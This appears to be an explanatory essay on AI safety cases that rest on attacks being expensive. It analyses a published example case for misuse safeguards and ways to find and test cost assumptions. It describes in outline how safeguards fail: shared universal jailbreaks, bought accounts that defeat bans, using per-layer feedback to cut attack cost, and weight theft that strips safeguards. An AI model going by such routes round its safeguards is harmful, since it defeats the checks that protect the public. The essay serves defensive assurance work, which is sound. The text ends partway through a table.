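# Safety cases that rely on attacks being expensive: how the assumption fails, and how to find and test it

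## What a safety case is and where the cost of an attack enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and someone with authority, such as a board of directors or a regulator, relies on it to decide whether the system may go into service. The practice comes from engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Chemical plants, railways, offshore installations and military aircraft also have safety cases.

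Before safety cases, assurance mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the change to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that rules gave firms little reason to think through everything that might go wrong with their own system. A safety case shifts the burden of proof, because the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence that the method works, though most practitioners believe it does. Engineers pejoratively use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

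Developers of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) became interested in safety cases around 2024, and the practice is still new in their field. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already admitted in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that they did not yet know how to write a full and correct safety case.

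### Claims, arguments and evidence

The top claim of a safety case states what "safe enough" means. In one example from the 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues, it means that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument consists of smaller claims that together imply the top claim, and reasons why the evidence supports each of them. The evidence is anything a reviewer can check, such as test results, expert judgements or records of how the developer trained the system.

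Suppose a developer claims that its assistant will not help an untrained person carry out a serious cyberattack. As evidence, the developer reports that twenty hired testers spent two weeks trying to get such help and failed. This result isn't enough to support the claim by itself. The developer also has to explain why the testers were at least as able and persistent as the people the claim is about, and why the version they tested resembles the one on sale.

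A safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which its author stands by it. These include who may use the system, how long the case holds, and what the author assumes. One possible assumption that Buhl and colleagues mention is that a safeguard resists jailbreaking. The cost of an attack often enters the case through an assumption like this, which a reader can easily overlook.

### Why the argument turns on cost

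When tests show that a model is too weak to help users do harm, whatever they try, the developer can argue from inability. That argument stops working as models improve, and the developer then has to argue from safeguards. Safeguards are any measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, using classifiers to block harmful requests and answers, and banning accounts. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole class of harmful requests. Developers use red teams, which are people or programs that attack the system, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Uplift, the harm that the system adds beyond what attackers could do without it, is the quantity that ultimately matters.

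No known safeguard stops every attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) calls a technical guarantee of safety unrealistic and recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to raise the cost of attacks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of image recognition. Researchers have written over 9,000 papers in about a decade on making image recognition models resist manipulated inputs, yet an attacker with full access to a model still finds such inputs easily. Shah, Irpan and colleagues aim to make improper access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing".

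A careful developer usually claims that defeating the safeguard costs more than attackers will spend, rather than that nobody can defeat it. This claim relies on a cost assumption, a premise that defeating the safeguard costs at least a stated amount. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a complete case of this type, including its tree of claims, for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. In that case, a red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and a quantitative model converts that time into an estimate of the harm the assistant still adds.

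### The argument in numbered premises

Stripped of detail, the argument has this form:

1. Causing the harm with this system requires defeating safeguard S.
2. Defeating S costs at least *c*.
3. No relevant attacker will spend as much as *c*.
4. Therefore the system does not add the harm.

The cost may be money, time, skill or computation. If an attack costs less than the threshold *c*, the case no longer supports its conclusion.

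The form is valid, so the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. If a relevant attacker caused the harm with this system, that attacker would have defeated S (premise 1) and spent at least *c* doing so (premise 2). But no relevant attacker spends that much (premise 3), so no relevant attacker causes the harm.

In the premises, "relevant" has to cover everyone who might use the system for this harm. If the author considers only amateurs, the conclusion holds only for amateurs. S has to include every obstacle the attacker faces. Shah and colleagues describe several ways to reach a model's dangerous capabilities. A user can send requests, use a fine-tuning service (which lets customers train the model further on their own data), or steal the model. If S is a classifier that screens requests, an attacker can still use the fine-tuning service or steal the model, so premise 1 is false.

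Actual safety cases are less absolute than this. Clymer and colleagues accept that some attackers will succeed, and they put a limit on the expected harm. They replace premise 3's flat denial that any attacker will spend enough with a distribution of how much many different people would spend. Their argument still compares the cost of an attack with what attackers are willing to spend.

An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A reviewer of a safety case therefore has to check whether the smaller claims imply the top one and whether the evidence supports the smaller claims. The reviewer needs to confirm validity only once, because it depends only on the argument's form, but a sound argument can later become unsound because premises 2 and 3 concern things that change.

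Write C(*t*) for the lowest cost at which any relevant attacker can defeat S on date *t*, and W(*t*) for the most that any of them will spend on it. Premise 2 then reads C(*t*) ≥ *c* and premise 3 reads W(*t*) < *c*. Given premise 1, the argument is sound on exactly those dates when

W(*t*) < *c* ≤ C(*t*).

Suppose the threshold is $10,000, the most motivated attacker would spend $6,000, and the cheapest attack costs $15,000 on the day of release. Five months later, somebody posts a working jailbreak on a forum. The next person can use it after an evening of reading, so the cost of the cheapest attack, C(*t*), falls to perhaps $50. The most any attacker would spend, W(*t*), can also rise, since a larger group of attackers is more likely to include someone with a lot of money. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a short introduction to the case by Clymer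 and colleagues, predicts both changes after release, with new methods of evasion appearing and more people trying them.

None of this changes the written case. The figure *c* and the pre-release test report are still correct for the day of the test, and the reasoning is still valid. A reviewer who rereads the case for logical errors will therefore find none, even though premise 2 is no longer true.

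A published estimate shows how closely the cost of an attack is tied to the date it was measured. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a reusable universal jailbreak for a given model and type of harm. For some combinations, no candidate worked universally, so the result is a lower bound. With 95% confidence, finding such a jailbreak costs at least $14,200, if one exists. This is the kind of number premise 2 needs, but it comes from a finite set of candidate techniques. It also depends on what the model's provider charges per query, so a price cut would lower it even if the safeguard stayed the same. The estimate covers only the cost of finding a jailbreak, and someone who copies one that has already been found pays far less.

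Safety engineers have long treated a safety case as a document that its owners maintain from the first design until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. This criticism is less fair to Clymer and colleagues, whose hypothetical developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and corrects the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. But it does apply to any case that its owner stops updating. If the argument in such a case depends on premise 2, nobody can tell from the document whether the argument still holds.

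### Three kinds of case that contain the premise

The most familiar kind of case concerns safeguards on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own machines and is available to users through an app or a programming interface. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer offers cash for reported jailbreaks and also buys them on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend. This purchasing rule puts premises 2 and 3 into practice, since a jailbreak may exist and be for sale, but the case still holds as long as novices would not pay the asking price.

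All this assumes that the attacker has to go through the developer's service. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy can run it elsewhere. Shah and colleagues point out that further training then easily removes the safeguards. A safety case for a hosted model therefore usually also assumes that stealing the weights is expensive. A developer might argue that very few employees can access the weights, each only for as long as the work requires, and that the software around them is so well hardened that only a government could afford to break in. Here *c* is the cost of an intrusion, and it drops as soon as someone finds a flaw in that software. Shah and colleagues also mention a slower path, in which the attacker uses the model's answers to build an approximate copy. They think refusals might keep the dangerous capabilities out of such a copy, but they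 leave the question open.

In the remaining kind of case, the attacker gets the capability without attacking the guarded system. Frontier development currently takes so much computation, energy, capital and expertise that only a handful of companies manage it, as Buhl and colleagues observed in 2024. A developer that restricts a dangerous model to vetted customers may therefore argue that no attacker could afford to build or buy an equally capable one. A similar argument applies to a model from which the developer has removed a capability. Shah and colleagues consider removal complete if restoring the capability is about as expensive as creating it in a model that never had it. They add that researchers dispute whether any current method truly removes knowledge from a model.

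Once attackers can cheaply obtain an equivalent model elsewhere, the total danger rises, but the guarded system gives them less uplift because they no longer need it. A safety case whose top claim is about uplift may still hold. If the developer has instead promised that attackers won't get the capability, the case fails even though the system and its safeguards haven't changed.

### A fallen cost, a mismeasured cost and a bad inference

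When somebody defeats a safeguard cheaply after release, the attack may have been cheap all along rather than become cheaper. Perhaps the developer's red team had too little time or skill and reported a cost of $15,000, when an able attacker could have done the job for $500 on the first day. Premise 2 would then have been false when the author wrote it. Capability testers have made a similar mistake by getting too little out of the models they tested. Shah and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand, who in 2024 improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, by means that included giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step.

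A safety case can also fail because its conclusion does not follow from its premises, even when they are true. Shah and colleagues describe a "naive argument" that if the developer cannot cause harm with its own model, an outsider cannot either. Even if the developer's staff really did fail, an outsider may succeed by putting in much more effort. The argument lacks the premise that the testers tried at least as hard as any attacker will. To make such a premise believable, Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team advantages that attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or safeguards with looser settings.

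A careful reader can find a bad inference in a safety case from the document alone. Finding a mismeasured attack cost takes a better test of the same system, which the developer could have run before release. If the cost fell after release, no earlier test would have found the problem.

After an incident, an investigator can ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing for the same money on the day of release, with the tools and knowledge available then. If so, the developer mismeasured the cost. The answer is less clear when the technique was possible at release but nobody had thought of it. In that case the cost on that day included the search for the technique, and the investigator has to judge how long that search would have taken.

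## Finding the cost assumptions in an argument

An investigator can ask whether an attack has become cheaper only if someone has noticed that the safety case depends on the attack being expensive. Authors seldom state this assumption as a numbered claim, so a reviewer has to look for it. More often it is part of what they mean by "effective" or "conservative", or part of an unstated step between a test result and the claim the result is meant to support.

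### Asking what would survive free attacks

The quickest way to find the assumption is to imagine that attacks cost nothing. The reviewer works down from the top claim:

1. List every claim, every piece of evidence and every side-claim (a statement that has to be true for the smaller claims to imply the larger one). If a side-claim is missing, write it in.
2. Suppose that from tomorrow anyone can defeat the safeguard for free. Ask of each item whether it would still be true, and whether it would still support the claim above it.
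3. Mark every item that fails on either count.
4. Repeat this for each other route to the capability, such as fine-tuning, theft of the weights or an equivalent model elsewhere. Then repeat it supposing that the first attacker pays in full and everyone afterwards pays nothing.

Writing in the missing side-claims is tedious, but it reveals many cost assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a cybersecurity case. A developer claims that it would detect any new type of attack within one day, revise its safety case within five days, and take the system offline within one day after that. Together these claims imply a limit of seven days only if no time passes between the steps. A reviewer who checked each claim separately would miss that condition.

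A cost of zero is unrealistic, but it lets the reviewer see which claims depend on cost without first estimating how far the cost might fall.

### The test applied to a complete case

The example case by Clymer and colleagues is good to practise on because its claim tree is short and public. The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise the risk of some class of harms above the risk limit. C1 narrows the danger to one pathway, in which the assistant helps novices. C2 is that the risk from this pathway stays below the limit as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its policies. C3 is that the safeguards will stay in place. The table covers the claims at the ends of the branches.

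| Claim | What it says | If attacks were free |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Only the novice pathway could exceed the risk limit | Holds, if experts judged the model without safeguards |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within a month | Holds, since the developer can restrict access |
| C2.2.1.2 | The test requests resemble what real attackers would ask | Holds |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones | Holds |
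| C2.2.1.4 | Red team members are more competent on average than novices, competitively resourced and motivated | True, but no longer supports its parent |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Holds |
| C2.2.2 | The estimate of the time that account bans cost is conservative | False |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model is conservative, given the test results | True at best, but no longer supports its parent |
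| C2.2.4 | The model bounds the risk for a month or more after safeguards suddenly fail | Holds only if free attacks attract no extra attackers |
| C2.3 | The estimated risk is below the limit | False |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place | Depends on the wording |

C2.2.1.4 is easy to miss because it would still be true if attacks were free, since the red team would be no less skilled. But the red team's skill matters only because a less able novice should need at least as long to get past the safeguards, and that side-claim fails once novices can copy somebody else's work. C2.2.1.4 also compares averages, whereas the safety case depends on the cheapest attack, which one unusually able outsider could find. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting their red team, after release, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them with the same resources as a novice. Before release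 there is much less to find, because outsiders have not yet had access to the new model.

C2.2.2 relies on converting each ban into a number of hours. Constant bans would slow the red team down and make its results erratic, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their score. To set the number of hours, a second team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team isn't allowed to use. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems too lax, since the price of an account can change while the checks stay the same. If somebody starts selling verified accounts, replacing a banned one may cost an attacker a few dollars and take almost no time.

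In C2.2.3, the uplift model converts the red team's hours into expected harm. The calculation would still work for attacks that took no time, since an analyst could enter zero hours and get the risk of the AI model without safeguards. But the case cites only expert assessment to support the uplift model's six assumptions and its parameters. One of those parameters is how long attackers keep trying, so the case relies here on an expert's guess for premise 3 of the numbered argument (that no relevant attacker will spend enough).

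C2.2.4 is unusual because it addresses the very event the reviewer is imagining. Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to reach the limit, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time. Most arguments from safeguards would be better with such a claim. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the harm or when. People who would never have spent weeks on jailbreaking might well attempt the harm once they no longer have to.

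C3 has two wordings. In the paper's summary, the safeguards will be "kept in place and maintain effectiveness"; in the full case, they will be kept in place "or improved". If attacks became free, only the summary's wording would become false, because a classifier that everyone knows how to evade is still in place. The evidence supports only the full case's weaker wording. It consists of the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems "motivated and capable" of removing the safeguards. That judgement is another cost assumption, about theft of the weights.

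### Common forms of the assumption

Cost assumptions often take one of four forms. In the first, a safety case assumes that every attacker must bear the full cost of discovery. For example, if a red team needs 300 hours to find a working technique, the case may assume that each novice needs 300 hours too. But someone who finds the technique could sell it to 100 buyers and recover the cost by charging each of them the price of three hours' work. Clymer and colleagues themselves point out that people with no wish to cause harm may find and share jailbreaks.

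Another form of the assumption treats hours as money. Clymer and colleagues measure the red team's effort in hours, define a novice partly as someone with less than $30,000, and have the developer buy jailbreaks according to their price. Converting between hours and dollars requires assuming a wage. At $150 an hour, 100 hours of work costs $15,000, which looks safe against a threshold of $10,000. But a student with less than $500 may have 100 hours to spare over a free summer. An attacker who automates the search pays for computation instead, so neither the hours nor the wage is a good guide to the cost.

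Authors also multiply the cost of getting past one layer of defence by the cost of getting past the next. Suppose a safeguard has three layers that each stop 99 out of 100 attempts. An attacker who must get past all three at once, and learns only whether the whole attempt worked, needs about 100 × 100 × 100 attempts, or a million. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt, and keep the parts that already work, needs about 100 + 100 + 100, or 300. At ten cents an attempt, that is $30 instead of $100,000. Clymer and colleagues avoid this mistake with account bans by adding the hours lost to bans to the other hours an attack takes.

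Finally, an author may assume that a novice works alone. Clymer and colleagues state this assumption, giving "lone wolf" as an equivalent term for a novice. It also affects C2.2.1.3, which passed the free-attack test. The tested safeguards count as a conservative stand-in partly because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day. A group that divides up the work could use more, and so could someone who collects answers to sell. Imagining free attacks doesn't reveal this assumption because it concerns the number of people involved, so the reviewer has to ask about accomplices separately.

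### Searching for defeaters

One way to decide whether to believe a cost assumption is to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed this method as a basis for confidence in assurance cases, the wider family of structured arguments that includes safety cases. They observed that there was no agreed way to explain how much confidence such a case deserves, and proposed that a claim gains support as reasons to doubt it are eliminated. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

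An argument of this type, called an eliminative argument, lists all the sources of doubt its author can identify and shows why particular doubts no longer apply. Take the claim that a novice needs at least 100 hours to get past a safeguard, based on a red team that needed 100 hours. There are three types of defeater to look for:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim itself is false. For example, somebody is selling a working jailbreak for the price of a day's work.
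- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the testers owned shares in the developer and had no wish to delay the release.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why good evidence doesn't support the claim. The testers may really have needed 100 hours, but without the help of other AI models, which novices are free to use.

The method has had some industrial use. BlackBerry QNX applied eliminative induction to the 2018 certification of its operating system, after years of using other notations. The company says the method let people doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

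Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing assurance cases, also uses defeaters but starts from the positive argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence in a case from four perspectives: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, whether the case withstands determined challenge, and what risks remain. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* calls eliminative argumentation a "contrary approach" because its users try to refute every reason the top claim could be false instead of arguing directly that it is true.

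The choice between them affects what a later reader finds about a cost assumption. In an eliminative argument, "someone may share the jailbreak" appears in the list of doubts, with or without an answer. In Assurance 2.0, the same doubt attaches to a particular claim or side-claim and can become a small argument of its own. Until somebody resolves it, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. This strict rule suits a premise whose failure would overturn the conclusion.

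The choice of who looks for the assumptions matters as much as the notation. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write their own safety case tend to reason towards the answer they want, and recommend giving people the explicit job of finding flaws. The team first challenges its own case, for instance by imagining that it has failed and asking what the most likely reason is. Colleagues who did not work on the case then attack it, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch.

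A thorough search for defeaters can expose bad inferences, weak tests and costs that were already too low when measured. It can't find defeaters that nobody has thought of, and it is less useful against costs that fall later. A reviewer who looks for jailbreaks on sale in March and finds none has refuted that defeater only for March. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a category of "contextual doubt" for conditions outside the developer's control, and monitoring those conditions while the system is in use.

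### Ranking doubts and assigning probabilities

A serious search produces more defeaters than a team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues would begin with any that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the case or the system. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (*w*ₚ × *P* + *w*ᵢ × *I*) / (*w*ₑ × *E*)

Here *P* is the probability that the doubt is justified, *I* is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if someone refuted the doubt, and *E* is the effort needed to settle it. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights *w*. In the worked example, one doubt is that new types of attack can go undetected for weeks (*P* = 0.75, *I* = 0.08, *E* = 0.6). Another is that managers under commercial pressure won't follow the shutdown procedure (*P* = 0.65, *I* = 0.03, *E* = 0.8). With all weights equal to 1, the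 doubts score 1.38 and 0.85, so the team investigates detection first.

Equal weights would be a poor choice for cost assumptions. For example, a doubt about the attack cost with *P* = 0.3, *I* = 0.4 and *E* = 0.6 would score 1.17 and rank below the doubt about detection, even though refuting it would raise confidence five times as much. Barrett and colleagues notice that impact values tend to be much smaller than probabilities and advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. A simpler remedy is to put every doubt about a cost assumption that the argument depends on at the top of the list, whatever its score.

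To find *I*, the team needs a probability for the top claim. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate it. One is to multiply the probabilities of all the parts. The other, the sum of doubts, adds up the probabilities that each part is false and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a fragment with seven parts, using illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplication gave about 0.17. The doubts summed to 1.5, so the sum of doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. For 95% confidence in this fragment, each part would need a probability of about 99.3% by either method.

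Multiplication is exact only if the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues say that summing the doubts also assumes independence, but it doesn't, because the chance that at least one part is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Dependence matters most when a safety case gives two arguments for one claim. If each argument fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, both fail only one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same cost assumption, a single leaked jailbreak can defeat them together, and the second argument adds little. A reviewer who has marked the cost-dependent claims can easily see this overlap.

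Critics doubt that such figures mean much. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway studied the quantitative methods and found that proponents illustrate them with examples instead of testing them, and that some of the methods produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Each extra claim with any uncertainty also lowers the resulting figure, so a more thorough case can look worse than a careless one.

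Bloomfield and Rushby expect their approach to avoid the worst of this, because they assign conservative probabilities, and only to arguments that have already passed a check for soundness. But they agree that the absolute values mean little and that the probabilities are more useful for comparing versions of an argument. That seems right, and it means that a calculated probability of 95% is not a sufficient reason to release a system.

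The inputs are just as hard to defend. Barrett and colleagues obtained some of them from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing a different expert and revising its estimate over several rounds. Across ten runs, the probability for each doubt had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues also tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, and it was better calibrated than a public forecasting site, but few of those questions can have resembled forecasting the future price of a jailbreak.

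### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for the US Army that deals more directly with the future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. This definition fits the cost assumption well, since a safety case has to hold for months after the test that supports it.

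Planners using the method first collect the assumptions and pick out the important ones, whose negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar calls them "load-bearing" in his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*. The free-attack test is an extreme version of this negation test. The planners then set a time horizon and look for vulnerable assumptions, which some plausible event within that horizon would make false. For a safeguard and a horizon of six months, such events include the publication of a universal jailbreak, a cut in the price per query, and the release of an equally capable model with downloadable weights. One event makes an assumption vulnerable, but the planners should list several because each may need a different response.

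For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planners prepare signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Signposts are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in the assumption's vulnerability. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true (or, if its failure would be welcome, to make it false). Hedging actions prepare the organisation for its failure. Dewar gives the example of an unreliable car. Having it repaired before an important evening is a shaping action, and joining an auto club that will come to the rescue is a hedging action. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer buys jailbreaks off the black market and repairs weaknesses every 24 hours, which are shaping actions meant to keep attacks expensive. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills in which staff practise responding to a new attack, which is a hedging action.

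Signposts are the hardest of these to get right for a safeguard. Dewar and colleagues require them to be unambiguous and not the product of deliberate deception. Attackers have good reason to keep a cheap method secret, and sellers have good reason to advertise jailbreaks that don't work. The absence of offers on a forum is therefore a poor signpost, and so is an untested offer.

The method is particularly good at recovering assumptions that people have stopped noticing. Dewar describes organisations in which an assumption was once explicit, then disappeared into standard procedures and eventually became impossible to question. Planning can also create new assumptions. For example, a developer that adds account bans to make attacks more expensive now depends on new accounts being hard to get. Dewar suggests showing an outsider the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions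 we could think of", and waiting for the outsider to add something obvious. He reports that this reveals some of the most critical hidden assumptions, and that a typical application finds one or two.

A planner can complete assumption-based planning without checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so the method can't replace a search for defeaters. It also doesn't produce a probability or a cost. Dewar admits that planners cannot hope to find every way a plan could fail, and the 1993 report calls the method "not a panacea". The evidence that it works is mostly users' testimony, since nobody can count the surprises it prevented.

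### The assumption register

However an assumption is found, somebody has to record it where the next reviewer will see it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand. For each entry, they would ask whether they understand it and whether their decision depends on it. A gap that the decision doesn't depend on can stay. They would fill the register by going through every claim and assumption with a fixed set of guidewords, as chemical engineers do when they look for hazards. For a cost, the words might be "none", "less", "sooner" and "someone else".

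A register of cost assumptions can be just as simple. The entry below continues the earlier example, in which the cheapest known attack cost $15,000 on the day of release and the threshold was $10,000. The other details are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Getting past the classifiers and identity checks costs at least $10,000, even for someone who buys or copies another person's method |
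| Unit | US dollars, with skilled work counted at $150 an hour |
| Attacker | An untrained person or small group, able to hire help, who would spend at most $6,000 |
| Date | Red team finished on 14 June; market search on the same day |
| Evidence | Cheapest successful attack took 100 hours, or $15,000; the search found no cheaper working jailbreak on sale |
| Margin | 1.5 ($15,000 divided by $10,000) |
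| Owner | The head of safeguards, by name, with authority to order a new test and restrict access |
| Expiry | 14 September, or earlier if the estimate falls below $12,000, a universal jailbreak becomes public or the price per query drops |

The statement has to cover attackers who buy or copy an attack, or the entry will wrongly count the cost of discovery for every attacker. The unit field includes the wage so that readers who disagree with it can recalculate the cost. The owner has to be one person rather than "the safety team", because each member of a team can leave an expired entry for someone else to notice.

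The expiry field has a precedent in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues. That case's scope includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and the developer must prepare a new case once improvements have used up the buffer. Similarly, when a cost assumption's expiry date passes, every claim that relies on the entry counts as unsupported until the owner supplies new evidence.

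## Setting the threshold: who would attack and what they would spend

The sample register entry lists a threshold of $10,000 and an attacker who would spend at most $6,000, but not the basis for either figure. Both depend on who is attacking. A safeguard that takes two weeks to defeat will stop nearly everyone who is merely curious, but it won't stop an intelligence agency. The AI Security Institute regards this as a key difficulty with safeguard tests, because a developer can't base a release decision on a test result without knowing what result a given level of risk requires.

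In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer starts from a risk limit. Developers often rank risks in words such as "high", so it first assigns each rank a number, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. Its limit is the risk that a less capable assistant would pose without safeguards, and it tries to reduce the guarded assistant's risk to that level. The threshold is the attack cost at which expected harm just reaches the limit, and calculating it requires deciding whose attacks to count.

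### Classes of attacker

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. They count a project as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it trying to cause large-scale harm. Their risk calculation leaves out the money, so a novice's limit is how long they will work before giving up.

All other attackers fall under claim C1, that only the novice pathway could exceed the risk limit. The claim is plausible where the assistant adds little to what experts could do without it, but less plausible if it makes them much faster.

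An older method scores the attack instead of the person. *CEM:2022* (2022) lists the points that evaluators use to measure "attack potential" under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. The last two columns below apply those points to a hypothetical jailbreak. An expert finds it in 100 hours over two and a half weeks, and then somebody with no relevant skill copies it in an evening.

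| Factor | Points | Finding it | Copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Access needed | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 | 1 |
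| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 1 |

A total of 9 or less is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A product claimed to resist attackers of Moderate potential fails if any attack rated at 19 points or less succeeds.

The points imply exchange rates between factors such as expertise and time. Needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points to an attack's score, about the same as needing between one and two months instead of a day. Because attackers can trade one factor for another, evaluators score the combination with the lower total. But Common Criteria says the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. A developer who uses them for a chatbot gets a rough ranking of attacks, not their cost in dollars.

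Because of the gap between 14 and 1, it also matters which total a safety case uses. The smartcard version of the scale scores finding an attack and using it separately. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure devices, less than a day's work scores 1 point for finding the attack and 3 for using it, and more than four months scores 6 and 10. The scale therefore gives more weight to the time that every attacker needs. Evaluators then add the two scores because, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), both phases together make up the complete attack. For a jailbreak that others can copy, the sum is misleading, and a safety case should compare its threshold with the score for use alone.

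*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of "operational capacity" for the theft of a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definitions for the theft of research know-how. Each level describes a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
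| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; the insider already has access |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

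RAND warns that the levels are thresholds on a continuum and combine several qualities into one scale. Two of its other warnings matter more for a cost assumption. First, its feasibility estimates are for a single operation, and several attempts together are more likely to succeed. An operation with a 10% chance of success, repeated independently 20 times, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The leading states can mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, though not all against the same company. The second warning is about prices. A way of breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns one pays far less to use it again. The budget for one operation therefore doesn't include the value of everything the attacker can use in it.

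These classes don't correspond to each other, since a novice may have three times the budget of a level 2 attacker but less skill than a level 1 attacker. This matters if the novice can hire help, because $30,000 buys 200 hours of skilled work at $150 an hour, or five weeks full-time. A safety case that assumes the novice won't hire help needs a reason, such as the difficulty of finding an expert who will take the job and not report it.

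The choice of description should depend on the route to the harm. For requests to a hosted model, the novice is a sensible starting point because there are so many possible users. For theft of the weights, RAND's levels are more useful because they include infrastructure and insiders. Attack-potential points suit a single component, especially one that an evaluator can take into a laboratory. If a case covers several routes or classes, its author should add up the expected harm from all of them, because three classes that are each just below the risk limit add up to almost three times the limit.

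### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues' uplift model compares a world where the assistant doesn't exist with one where it is available behind safeguards. A version without safeguards comes in as an intermediate step. The symbols are as follows:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *A*ₙₒₙₑ, *A*ₚᵣₑ, *A*ₚₒₛₜ | No assistant; assistant without safeguards; assistant with safeguards | Definitions |
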